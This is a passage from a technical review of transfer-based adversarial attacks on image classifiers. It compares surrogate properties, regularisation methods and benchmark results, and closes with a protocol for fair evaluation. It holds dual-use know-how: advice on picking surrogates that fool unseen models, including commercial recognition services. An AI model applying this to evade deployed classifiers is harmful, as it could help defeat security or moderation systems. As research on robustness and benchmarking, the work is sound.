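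Across model pairs, transferred attacks did more damage relative to a direct attack on the target when the cosine was higher, and the correlation was statistically significant. The regularisation experiment is closer to an intervention. For each kind of classifier, the strongly regularised surrogate transferred better on average, despite having about the same test accuracy. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. The main findings held in a second experiment, in which attackers added up to 30 features to malicious Android apps to evade a malware detector.

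The researchers explain the benefit of regularisation partly by the variability of the loss, which measures how much the surrogate's loss at a given point depends on the sample of training data:

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L_s(x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L_s(x,y)\big]^2$$

The averages run over surrogates trained on different datasets $D$ from the same source. If $V$ is high, a peak that the attacker finds in one surrogate's loss may disappear after retraining on new data, and so may well be absent from the target too. With ten training sets, classifiers with a more variable loss were worse surrogates. But regularisation also changed the gradients' alignment, so this doesn't isolate variability as the cause. Demontis and colleagues also found that attacks that corrupt the training data instead of the test image transferred better from some support vector machines with a more variable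 loss. An attacker would also have to train an ImageNet network many times to measure $V$ directly.

### Locally noisy gradients

A surrogate's gradient can also vary from one point to the next around a single image. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, suspected that this local noise is specific to each network and hides a direction that networks share. They averaged it out by computing the gradient at $m$ randomly perturbed copies of the image:

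$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla L_s(x+\xi_i)$$

Each $\xi_i$ is Gaussian noise, here with a standard deviation of 15 on the 0–255 scale. The cosine between this average and the target's gradient rose steadily as $m$ grew in both ImageNet pairs measured, one within the VGG family and one from DenseNet-121 to VGG13.

Averaging also raised the mean success rate over 20 pairs of models, from 47.4% to 71.6%, at a budget of 15 and with 100 gradient computations per image for either attack. The ordinary attack took 100 small steps, while the averaged one took five large steps and averaged gradients over 20 copies at each. The larger steps don't explain the gain. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and VGG13 as the target, five large steps succeeded 58.7% of the time without averaging and 82.2% with it, while 100 small steps succeeded 62.2% of the time.

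This is some of the best causal evidence for any predictor, because the surrogate's weights, architecture and accuracy stay the same. Wu and colleagues also split the gradient of a ResNet-34 at one image into its smoothed part and the remainder. A small step in either direction fooled the ResNet, but only steps along the smoothed part easily fooled a DenseNet. This result illustrates the idea well, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single image.

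Smoothing the gradients cannot make up for a poor surrogate. LeNet, an old and small network, classifies only 76.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Averaging its gradients changed the success rate of its single-step attacks against a ResNet-20 from 29.0% to 28.7%.

### Accuracy, size and depth

A surrogate's accuracy, the share of clean images it classifies correctly, matters for transfer when it is very low. A single-step attack from the low-accuracy LeNet fooled a DenseNet 28.7% of the time, while the same attack from ResNet-20, which had 92.4% accuracy, fooled it 71.6% of the time. Among accurate surrogates, accuracy is almost no help in predicting transfer. For the differently trained surrogates of Zhang and colleagues, the correlation between accuracy and transfer success ranged from −0.26 to 0.29, depending on the dataset, target and budget. Their regularised surrogates were all more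 than 90% accurate, so these correlations do not rule out that a large loss of accuracy would reduce transfer.

Size is harder to assess because researchers measure it by both the number of parameters and the number of layers. When Wu and colleagues attacked VGG19 from many ImageNet models, the best surrogates combined low test error with few parameters. They then varied the depth of digit classifiers with 500 units in each hidden layer. Single-step attacks generated from networks with two hidden layers succeeded 50.2% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% for four layers and 29.8% for eight. This is close to a controlled test of depth, although on a very easy task. The trend had exceptions on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-56 was a slightly better surrogate than ResNet-44 for attacking ResNet-20.

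The number of parameters looks like a poor predictor in a broader comparison. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) crafted adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet images and tested all 306 ordered pairs among 18 models from seven families. The two VGG networks stood out as surrogates because their examples transferred well to all the other models. They also had the most parameters, at 138 and 144 million, and eleven of the other sixteen models were more accurate. But they had only 16 and 19 layers, fewer than every other model except AlexNet. This is consistent with shallow surrogates transferring better, but the families differ in so many other ways that depth may not be the reason.

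### Architectural similarity

Researchers usually treat architectural similarity as a yes-or-no matter of whether two models belong to the same family. Su and colleagues found that, apart from those made on VGGs, most adversarial examples transferred only within the family. The results of Wu and colleagues for a five-step attack at a budget of 15 show a milder pattern:

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | DenseNet-161 |
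|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 57.2% | 40.0% | 43.2% |
| VGG13 | 26.8% | 90.7% | 11.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8% | 57.8% | 73.6% |

Each surrogate's adversarial examples transfer best to models in its own family, but the margin varies widely between surrogates. Examples made on DenseNet-121 transfer better to ResNet-18 than those made on ResNet-101 do, so a surrogate from the target's own family isn't always the best choice.

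Adversarial examples made on VGGs transferred to every target in one study but to few outside the VGG family in the other. Wu and colleagues used VGGs with batch normalisation, which the original versions lack, and this may have made the gradients noisier. Averaging the gradient raised VGG13's success rate against DenseNet-121 from 24.1% to 49.2%. But the studies also used partly different attacks, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. It is therefore safer to test the exact version of a surrogate than to rely on earlier results for its family.

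Transfer is also far from symmetric. Examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG13 58.7% of the time, but examples made on VGG13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. The cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this gap by itself. Differences in how easy the targets are to fool don't explain it either, because examples made on ResNet-18 fooled both at fairly similar rates, 58.0% and 49.2%. VGG13 seems to be a poor surrogate here, possibly because its gradient changes quickly away from the clean image.

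### A bound from smoothness and similarity

*TRS* (2021) combines gradient similarity and smoothness in one theorem. The paper is about defence: it trains an ensemble whose members don't share adversarial examples. A model is $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradient never changes faster than

$$\lVert\nabla L(x_1,y)-\nabla L(x_2,y)\rVert \le \beta\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a smoother model. If an attacker uses the gradient at the clean image to predict the loss at distance $\varepsilon$ from that image, the error is at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$. Doubling $\varepsilon$ quadruples this bound, so smoothness should matter more for large perturbations.

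The theorem covers a targeted attack that succeeds on the surrogate with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Let $\eta_s$ and $\eta_t$ be the error rates of surrogate and target on clean images, and let $S$ be the lowest cosine between their gradients over all inputs and labels. The probability of a successful transfer is then at least

$$(1-\alpha) - (\eta_s+\eta_t) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)+c_s(1-\alpha)}{c_t+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_t+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2S}$$

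The constants $c_s$ and $c_t$ measure the change in each model's loss relative to the length of its gradient, and both contain the error term $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$. A rougher model raises $c_s$ and lowers $c_t$, which weakens the guarantee, while a higher $S$ strengthens it.

The guarantee is very weak in practice. Even with a perfect attack, two perfect classifiers and the most favourable realistic constants ($c_s = -\varepsilon$ and $c_t = 0$), it reduces to $1-\sqrt{2-2S}$. The guaranteed chance of transfer is then 55% at $S = 0.9$ and falls to zero at $S = 0.5$. Real networks have average cosines far below 0.5, and their minimum cosines are lower still. The theorem identifies quantities worth measuring, but it does not explain the success rates that attackers get.

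*TRS* also gives an upper bound on transferability, which implies that smooth models with perpendicular gradients rarely share adversarial examples. Smoothness makes any agreement or disagreement between the models' gradients at the clean image persist further from that image, so it does not help the attacker by itself.

### How training trades one for the other

Zhang and colleagues measured both properties on surrogates trained in different ways, using ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNette, with three random seeds per setting. They took averages over real images instead of the worst case over all inputs. They measured the average cosine between the two models' gradients and the average largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. A smaller eigenvalue means a smoother model.

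As the adversarial training budget grew from zero, the surrogate quickly became much smoother, while its similarity to the targets declined slowly. At larger budgets, smoothness levelled off and similarity kept falling. This would explain why transfer rose with slightly robust surrogates and fell with strongly robust ones.

They argue that similarity declines because the surrogate is trained on a different distribution of images than the target was. They tested this with four kinds of data augmentation. Mixup blends two images and their labels, Cutmix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels, Cutout hides a region, and label smoothing gives the wrong classes a small probability. On CIFAR-10, all four lowered the cosine similarity with an ordinary VGG16, from 0.141 to between 0.035 and 0.103, and Cutout lowered it least. Attack success against four ordinary targets at 8/255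 also fell. Even at the lowest strength, Cutmix reduced the average success rate from 81.1% to 48.1%, and label smoothing reduced it to 50.4% despite making the surrogate smoother.

They also tried penalties that don't alter the training images. Input-gradient regularisation penalises the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image. Jacobian regularisation does the same for the gradients of the raw class scores. Weight-gradient regularisation penalises steepness in the weights, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains against a nearby worse set of weights. The success rates below are averages over four targets for untargeted PGD at 8/255:

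| Surrogate training | Cosine with VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 81.1% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial, small budget | 0.139 | 86.9% | 58.1% |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 0.139 | 95.0% | 67.9% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 0.185 | 94.1% | 69.8% |
| Weight-gradient regularisation | 0.153 | 90.5% | 31.4% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 97.1% | 52.1% |
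| SAM with input-gradient regularisation | 0.153 | 96.7% | 78.1% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 0.219 | 98.4% | 77.3% |

Input-gradient regularisation raises transfer success by 14 points on CIFAR-10 but barely changes the cosine similarity between surrogate and target gradients, which suggests that the gain comes from smoothness. SAM smooths the surrogate less than the two input penalties do, but aligns it better with other models. Combining SAM with an input penalty gives the best results on ImageNette by a wide margin.

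Examples from the surrogate trained with SAM and input-gradient regularisation also transferred better than those from the ordinary surrogate to three commercial image-recognition services. At 16/255, they succeeded 93.4% of the time on Alibaba Cloud, compared with 52.2% for the ordinary surrogate. The rates were 63.8% and 53.8% on Baidu, and 28.4% and 13.4% on Amazon Rekognition.

### How far the two factors go

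Across their surrogates, Zhang and colleagues correlated each property with transfer success, separately for every target and budget:

| Property of the surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the target | 0.59 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Smoothness | 0.42 to 0.77 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Success of the attack on the surrogate itself | −0.03 to 0.20 | −0.16 to 0.15 |
| Clean accuracy | −0.26 to 0.29 | −0.20 to 0.22 |

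A regression on similarity and smoothness together accounted for between 69% and 92% of the variation in success. Smoothness mattered more and similarity less as the attack budget grew, as expected from the error term $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$. With ResNet-50 as the CIFAR-10 target, the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.54 at 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255, while the correlation for similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.76. On ImageNette, however, similarity hardly lost importance against some targets.

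On CIFAR-10, adding input-gradient regularisation to SAM reduces the surrogate gradient's cosine similarity with VGG16's from 0.196 to 0.153. This barely lowers the average success rate at 8/255, but at 4/255 the rate falls from 75.9% to 61.7%. When the perturbation is small, the extra smoothness evidently helps transfer only a little, while the poorer gradient direction hurts it a lot.

Neither smoothness nor similarity reliably predicts transfer alone. Surrogates trained with input penalties were smoother than those trained with SAM on both datasets, but SAM transferred better in most of the CIFAR-10 comparisons and worse in most of the ImageNette ones. Similarity also failed to predict transfer to a target trained with Mixup. A surrogate trained the same way had a cosine similarity of 0.160 with the target, compared with 0.038 for an ordinary surrogate, yet the ordinary surrogate fooled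 the target 69.3% of the time and the Mixup surrogate only 54.4%. Zhang and colleagues could explain this by smoothness, since Mixup mostly made their CIFAR-10 surrogates rougher. But an account that uses two factors without fixing their relative weights can explain almost any result afterwards. The regressions have the same weakness, because they fit separate weights for each target and budget. A stronger test would fit the weights on one set of models and use them unchanged to predict success on another.

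On ReLU networks, the smoothness measure has the same weakness as AAI, the measure behind the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack. Second derivatives at a single image miss the jumps in the gradient where units switch on or off. The local noise that Wu and colleagues averaged out presumably includes many such jumps. Comparing gradients at nearby points would capture them.

### Evidence from vision transformers

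ImageNet vision transformers trained in the usual way are often weak surrogates for convolutional targets. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is their training, which normally includes heavy augmentation. They compared public versions of ViT-B/16 by using PGD at 16/255 to attack six convolutional networks, some of them adversarially trained. The usual version has 84.5% accuracy, and its attacks succeeded 38.9% of the time on average. A version trained with SAM has only 80.2% accuracy, but its attacks succeeded 60.6% of the time. For ViT-B/32, which uses larger image patches, the success rates were 39.3% with the usual training and 55.0% with SAM.

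This is further evidence against accuracy as a predictor of transfer. It is weaker evidence about augmentation, because the usual versions, unlike the SAM versions, were also pre-trained on a larger dataset.

In Awad and colleagues' results, replacing normally trained convolutional surrogates with a normally trained transformer helped attacks on a normally trained ViT-Base almost exactly as much as adversarially training the convolutional surrogates. The evidence is thin because it includes only one transformer surrogate, but it suggests that changing how a surrogate is trained can make up for an architecture that differs from the target's.

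### Interaction between perturbed regions

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* offers a rival account based on the perturbation itself. It divides the perturbation into regions, 16 by 16 in the experiments, and asks how much they depend on each other. Let $v(S)$ be the increase in the surrogate's loss when the attacker applies only the regions in a set $S$. Region $a$ then adds $g_a(S) = v(S\cup\{a\}) - v(S)$ to the regions already in $S$. The interaction between regions $a$ and $b$ is the difference that $b$ makes to this gain:

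$$I_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[g_a(S\cup\{b\}) - g_a(S)\big]$$

averaged over sets $S$ of the other regions, with weights taken from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings. If region $a$ alone raises the loss by 0.4, region $b$ alone by 0.3 and both together by 1.2, their interaction is 0.5 when there are no other regions.

According to the paper, perturbations with less interaction transfer better, and twelve existing methods all reduce interaction. These include momentum, LinBP, ghost networks, gradient averaging and adversarially trained surrogates. SGM appears in the paper's survey of methods but isn't one of the twelve.

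Interaction overlaps with smoothness. If the loss is quadratic around the image, with second-derivative matrix $H$, then each interaction is exactly

$$I_{ab} = \delta_a^{\top} H_{ab}\,\delta_b$$

where $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ are the two parts of the perturbation and $H_{ab}$ is the block of $H$ that links them. A perfectly linear loss has no interactions at all. Methods that smooth the surrogate should therefore reduce interaction whether or not interaction is what matters for transfer.

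The usual analysis treats an attack as gradient ascent on one fixed loss, so its results apply only approximately to LinBP and ghost networks. LinBP's update is not the gradient of the loss that its forward pass computes, and ghost networks change the loss at every step. According to the paper, some methods also may not reduce interaction on every input.

Its best causal evidence is that adding a penalty on interaction to the attack significantly improved transfer. Removing components of older methods that conflicted with low interaction usually helped too. But both changes alter the whole perturbation, including how much it relies on sharply curved parts of the loss, so they cannot separate the effect of interaction from that of smoothness.

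Low interaction is not sufficient for transfer. In the quadratic case, halving a perturbation cuts every interaction to a quarter, yet smaller perturbations transfer worse. The paper also claims to prove that multi-step attacks create more interaction than single-step ones and transfer less well. But in the results of Wu and colleagues, the five-step attack transferred better than the single-step one in 22 of 30 pairs, and the exceptions all had a VGG as the surrogate. The theory also doesn't readily explain why strongly robust surrogates transfer worse to ordinary targets than slightly robust ones, since strongly robust surrogates are smoother and their perturbations should interact even less. The theory is probably missing the direction of the target's gradient, which cannot be determined from interaction on the surrogate.

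### What to measure without the target

Measuring smoothness requires only the surrogate and some images. Measuring AAI also requires labels for the images. Interaction also depends only on the surrogate, but 256 regions form 32,640 pairs, and estimating the interaction of each pair takes many forward passes. None of these measures shows whether the surrogate's gradient points in a direction that other models share.

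To estimate how closely a surrogate's gradients match the target's, an attacker needs stand-ins for the target. Zhang and colleagues compared gradients among models of a single architecture that differed in training method and random seed. SAM was the only method whose gradients matched those of every other method better than ordinary training's did. The pattern largely held when they later measured similarity to a VGG16. They justify using stand-ins by the triangle inequality for angles. If the surrogate is within angle $a$ of the stand-in, and the stand-in is within angle $b$ of the target, then the surrogate and target are at most $a+b$ apart. But a cosine of 0.141 is an angle of 82 degrees, and two such angles add up to 164 degrees, which is too loose a bound to guarantee that the surrogate's and target's gradients are similar. Stand-ins are therefore useful only if they happen to resemble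 the target.

Measuring transfer to the stand-ins directly is usually the better test, because it includes the effects of similarity, smoothness and the attack budget without anyone having to weigh them. The stand-ins should come from several model families and include at least one adversarially trained model, since the best surrogate for ordinary targets may be a poor one for robust targets. Gradient cosines take much less computation than full attacks, as Demontis and colleagues point out, so they are useful for first narrowing a long list of candidate surrogates. For budgets around 16/255, the attacker should also keep the smoothest candidates, even if their cosines are slightly lower.

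## How the methods compare under the same settings

Most of the success rates so far come from papers that chose their own images, targets and settings, and even their results for the same baseline differ. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 67.0% of the time in *Blurred-Dilated Method for Adversarial Attacks* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), but 37.4% of the time in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Many methods improve on their baseline by less than this 30-point gap, so ranking them requires testing them under the same settings.

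### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They ran the model-related methods on top of MI-FGSM unless a method had its own way of updating the image. The targets were eight ordinary models and five defences. The ordinary models are four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers or hybrids (ViT, PiT, Swin and Visformer). The defences are an adversarially trained model, randomised smoothing, and three systems that clean the image before classifying it (HGD, NRP and DiffPure).

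The printed averages cover all 13 models, including ResNet-50, which is also the surrogate. Since almost every attack fools its own surrogate, this makes weak methods look better. It adds five points to MI-FGSM's average but less than one to DRA's. The averages below are recalculated from the individual scores without ResNet-50:

| Method | Convolutional (3) | Transformers (4) | Defences (5) | All 12 |
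|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, unchanged surrogate | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Ghost networks | 66.5% | 24.7% | 34.5% | 39.2% |
| SGM | 64.9% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| LinBP | 72.1% | 30.7% | 33.2% | 42.1% |
| MUP | 66.9% | 33.0% | 34.9% | 42.3% |
| IAA | 70.5% | 33.1% | 36.2% | 43.7% |
| DHF | 65.4% | 40.5% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| FAUG | 64.1% | 39.6% | 38.9% | 45.4% |
| Model Alignment | 90.6% | 59.2% | 51.0% | 63.6% |
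| BPA | 92.1% | 58.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| LLTA | 91.8% | 62.7% | 54.4% | 66.5% |
| AWT | 89.5% | 74.5% | 60.5% | 72.4% |
| DRA | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 85.8% |

Seven methods score between 39% and 45%, four between 64% and 72%, and DRA is far ahead. In the middle group, only BPA needs neither fine-tuning nor many gradients per step. With 1,000 images, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three points, so small differences between methods on one target mean little.

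Input diversity, which leaves the surrogate unchanged and computes one gradient per step, averages 45.6% on the same 12 targets, matching or beating all seven methods in the lowest group. The best image transformation in the benchmark, OPS, averages 90.4% from an unchanged ResNet-50 by combining gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image. DRA still does better than OPS on the adversarially trained model (70.8% against 60.9%) and on randomised smoothing (85.7% against 69.4%). Wang and colleagues advise against direct comparisons between categories because an attacker can combine methods from several of them. It is therefore more useful to test whether changing the surrogate still helps when the attack also transforms the image.

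### Scores that need care

The adversarially trained target misclassifies about 40% of the images even under the weakest attacks. Plain I-FGSM has a success rate of only 7.5% on ViT but 39.7% on this target. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, so most of those errors are probably on images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation.

SGM and LinBP both score 41.3% there, which is almost no transfer. If I-FGSM's 39.7% consists entirely of errors the model would make without the attack, SGM fools the model on only 1.6 of the remaining 60.3 percentage points, or 2.7% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. The same calculation gives 7.0% for BPA and 51.6% for DRA. Randomised smoothing seems to have a similar floor of about 26%.

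Wang and colleagues list ghost networks among attacks that use ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together. The basic ensemble attack in the same table fools each of the four at least 99.4% of the time. Ghost networks fool ResNet-50 99.3% of the time, but VGG-16 only 77.4% and Inception-v3 only 51.6%, which suggests that the attack used ResNet-50 alone. If so, it is unfair to rank ghost networks below ensembles of four networks, and their low score is weak evidence that they lack diversity.

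Ghost networks' 9.9% success rate on Swin is also suspicious, because it is far below MI-FGSM's 28.1%, while ghost networks beat MI-FGSM on every other target. The printed average includes the 9.9%, so any mistake happened before the averaging. Earlier results in *TransferAttack*, the benchmark's code library, list ghost networks as a model-related method, with success rates of 93.9% on ResNet-101, far above the rates on the other models, and 42.3% on Swin. These results support both suspicions, but confirming them would require the code and settings behind the 2026 run. Without Swin, ghost networks average 41.9%, close to SGM at 42.1% and LinBP at 42.6%.

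The earlier results, mostly from ResNet-18, also show how much the ranking depends on the surrogate. With ResNet-18, BPA led SGM by only eight points over eleven targets (48.4% against 40.2%), compared with 22 points with ResNet-50 in 2026. DHF beat both with 53.9%. Some of the targets also differed, so the surrogate may not account for the whole change.

### Why LinBP no longer leads SGM

In the tests by Guo and colleagues, LinBP beat SGM by 14 to 23 points. In the 2026 benchmark the two tie at 42.1%. The set-ups differ in at least five ways:

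| Setting | Guo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 | 16/255, or about 0.063 |
| Steps | 300 | 10 |
| Base attack | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
| Tuning | Best of nine decay factors for SGM | Settings from the code library |
| Targets | Five convolutional networks | Three convolutional networks, four transformers, five defences |

The budget is unlikely to be the cause, because LinBP led by 23 points at a budget of 0.05 and by 15 at 0.1, and the benchmark's budget lies between those two.

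The choice of targets explains part of the change. LinBP still leads SGM by seven points on the convolutional networks, but the two tie overall because LinBP trails by three on the transformers and by almost two on the defences. The attack settings probably matter as well, because LinBP's lead in the benchmark is only 1.6 points on Inception-v3, which both studies attacked.

LinBP benefits more from a long attack than the ordinary gradient does, and momentum seems to reduce its advantage. In the ten-step BPA experiments, LinBP led SGM by three points with PGD and by one with MI-FGSM. Tuning could also favor either method, because LinBP is sensitive to its starting layer and SGM to its decay factor. Separating these causes would require rerunning the experiments with one setting changed at a time.

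### Methods for vision transformers

For the transformer methods, the surrogate is ViT. These recalculated averages leave ViT out and include ResNet-50 as a target:

| Method | Convolutional (4) | Transformers (3) | Defences (5) | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | 58.3% | 59.6% | 37.9% | 50.1% |
| VDC | 63.9% | 68.7% | 41.8% | 55.9% |
| TGR | 68.9% | 68.5% | 44.3% | 58.6% |
| FPR | 73.1% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 59.0% |
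| ATT | 70.1% | 75.0% | 45.0% | 60.9% |
| LL2S | 84.3% | 85.8% | 57.7% | 73.6% |

LL2S leads by almost 13 points. FPR and TGR are nearly tied overall, and each does better on a different group of targets. In FPR's own paper, however, FPR was clearly ahead of TGR.

The benchmark has no MI-FGSM result with ViT as the surrogate, so we can compare these methods with each other but can't tell how much each one improves on the ordinary gradient. The overall averages for ViT and ResNet-50 aren't comparable either, because only the ResNet-50 averages include ViT as a target, and ViT is hard to attack. On the eleven targets shared by both surrogates, BPA averages 66.1% from ResNet-50 and LL2S averages 73.3% from ViT.

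### Do the gains survive a stronger attack?

TA-Bench, a 2023 benchmark by Li and colleagues, compares the methods more directly. The team includes the inventors of LinBP and MBA, though their own methods had mixed results. The benchmark used 5,000 images, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, and tuned each method on a separate set of 500 images. It ran every method twice, first with I-FGSM as the base attack and then with a much stronger one.

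Li and colleagues found the stronger attack by searching through combinations of existing techniques. At every step, it adds noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes, pads and shifts the image, and applies a form of momentum. Each step uses only one altered copy of the image, so it still needs just one gradient.

The next table gives average error rates on 15 models that were not used for tuning, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. RFA is the attack that uses a slightly robust surrogate.

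| Method | With I-FGSM | With the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged surrogate | 10.1% | 47.6% |
| SGM | 23.1% | 50.1% |
| LinBP | 21.2% | 47.0% |
| ConBP | 23.4% | 48.3% |
| LGV | 21.6% | 49.2% |
| MBA | 31.8% | 52.9% |
| RFA | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| DRA | 34.2% | 31.2% |

Every method at least doubles the success of I-FGSM, but most of the gains disappear with the stronger attack. SGM still improves on the unchanged surrogate by 2.5 points and MBA by 5.3, while LinBP falls slightly below it. RFA and DRA, the two best methods with I-FGSM, fall well below the unchanged surrogate.

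The result for DRA depends on the budget. In a second test at 16/255, against nine models, I-FGSM succeeded 23.0% of the time from the ordinary ResNet-50 and 86.6% from the DRA version, close to DRA's 85.8% in the 2026 benchmark. But the stronger attack reached 84.7% from the ordinary network and 85.3% from the DRA version, so DRA's lead shrank from 64 points to less than one. RFA did better at this budget, with 90.3%, and SGM reached 87.4%. DRA's large lead in the 2026 benchmark is therefore probably largely due to a weak base attack and a large budget.

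Adversarially trained targets are an exception. At 8/255, three of them averaged error rates of 5.8% under the stronger attack from the ordinary ResNet-50, 11.7% from the DRA version and 13.6% from RFA. Changing the surrogate's weights still helps against these targets, but the attacks mostly fail.

The backward-pass methods performed differently with surrogates other than ResNet-50. SGM improved the stronger attack with all eight surrogates that have skip connections. Over the 15 additional targets, it raised the error rate from 51.3% to 68.1% with the transformer Swin-B and from 44.5% to 60.4% with EfficientNetV2-M. LinBP's results varied widely. It produced the best result of all with ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, raising the error rate from 57.5% to 69.2%, but with EfficientNetV2-M it lowered the rate from 44.5% to 6.1%. Testing only with ResNet-50 would have understated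 SGM's benefit and missed both of these LinBP results.

### What each method costs

The benchmarks don't give every method the same amount of computation. The figures below come from the methods' original settings:

| Method | Gradients per step | Work before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SGM, LinBP, ConBP, BPA | 1 | Tuning only |
| Ghost networks, DHF, FAUG | 1 | Tuning only |
| MUP | 2 | Tuning only |
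| AWT | About 42 | Tuning only |
| LLTA | At least 80 | Tuning only |
| Model Alignment | 1 | One epoch of fine-tuning and a second model |
| LGV | 1 | Ten epochs of fine-tuning |
| MBA | One per sampled network | Ten epochs, with two gradients per batch |
| DRA | 1 | 20 epochs, or 160 hours on one V100 |

This changes how AWT's and LLTA's 2026 results should be read. PGN, the attack that AWT builds on, uses 40 gradients per step and scores 68.2% on the 12 targets. AWT's weight updates add about four points, and LLTA scores slightly less than PGN despite using more gradients. BPA's 64.0% is more impressive for the amount of computation it uses.

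Li and colleagues found the same problem with methods that average gradients. They compared three such methods, including variance tuning and Huang and Kong's method, with simple baselines that averaged the same number of gradients over randomly altered images. The baselines' adversarial examples transferred better. A method that averages 20 gradients should be compared with a baseline that also averages 20.

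Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute up front but adds none per attacked image. DRA trains for 20 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, which makes about 25.6 million single-image passes. AWT uses about 420 gradients per attacked image. Even if a training pass took no more compute than an attack gradient, DRA would use less compute than AWT only after about 60,000 attacked images. If the fine-tuned weights were published, later attackers could skip the training.

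An attacker can also use extra computation to attack several ordinary surrogates at once. In the 2026 benchmark, the basic attack on four convolutional networks averages 52.2% against the four transformers and five defences. On the same nine models, attacks from ResNet-50 alone average 27.7% with MI-FGSM, 34.4% with SGM, 54.6% with BPA and 82.2% with DRA. An attacker with four ready-made networks therefore does much better by attacking all of them than by applying SGM to one, though each step takes about four times as much computation. BPA on ResNet-50 alone does slightly better than the basic attack on all four networks.

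### A protocol for a fair comparison

The following protocol for untargeted attacks draws on these benchmarks and on the problems in them:

1. **Separate the models.** Use one group of models for tuning and another for the final test, with no shared training runs. Both groups should include convolutional networks and transformers, with and without adversarial training. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) divides 31 targets into these four groups. Add a few defences that process the image to the final test.

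2. **Choose several surrogates.** Test at least ResNet-50, a newer convolutional network and a transformer, and name the exact version of the weights. Wang and colleagues point out that newer ResNet weights in the torchvision library are more robust than the old ones. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark of ensemble attacks, likewise found earlier tests biased because they ignored the choice of surrogates and robust targets.

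3. **Fix the images.** Tune on about 500 images and test on 5,000 others that every model classifies correctly. This reduces the margin of error on a 50% score to about 1.4 points. If a weak classifier would exclude too many images, measure its success rate only on those it classifies correctly.

4. **Test real image files.** Round the pixel values, save each adversarial image as a PNG, and check that it is still within the budget. Then apply each target's normal resizing and cropping. In TA-Bench, restoring these steps raised the targets' accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.2% to 87.8%.

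5. **Use three budgets.** Run every attack at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Deng and colleagues' MI-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 had average success rates of 26.7%, 48.0% and 68.9% at these budgets, leaving out the surrogate. Include random noise of the same size as a control, since large distortions can cause errors on their own. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) adds stricter tests to the usual 16/255 one for a similar reason.

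6. **Use a weak and a strong base attack.** Run each method with MI-FGSM and with the combined attack from TA-Bench. For both, include the unchanged surrogate and a combination with SGM wherever the architecture allows it. Record results after 10, 50 and 100 steps, so that a method that improves slowly isn't judged too early.

7. **Tune every method equally.** Give old and new methods the same number of trials on the tuning models. For SGM this means searching over decay factors, and for LinBP over starting layers. Freeze all settings before attacking the test models.

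8. **Match the computation.** Count forward and backward passes, and let cheaper methods spend the difference on averaging gradients over altered copies of the image. Report training time, training data and extra models separately, along with the number of attacked images over which the attacker can spread that cost.

9. **Report the individual scores.** Repeat each random attack with at least three seeds. Give the success rate for every target, then separate averages for convolutional networks, transformers, adversarially trained models and other defences. Leave the surrogate out of all of them. Compare methods image by image when calculating the uncertainty, because two attacks on the same images tend to succeed and fail together.
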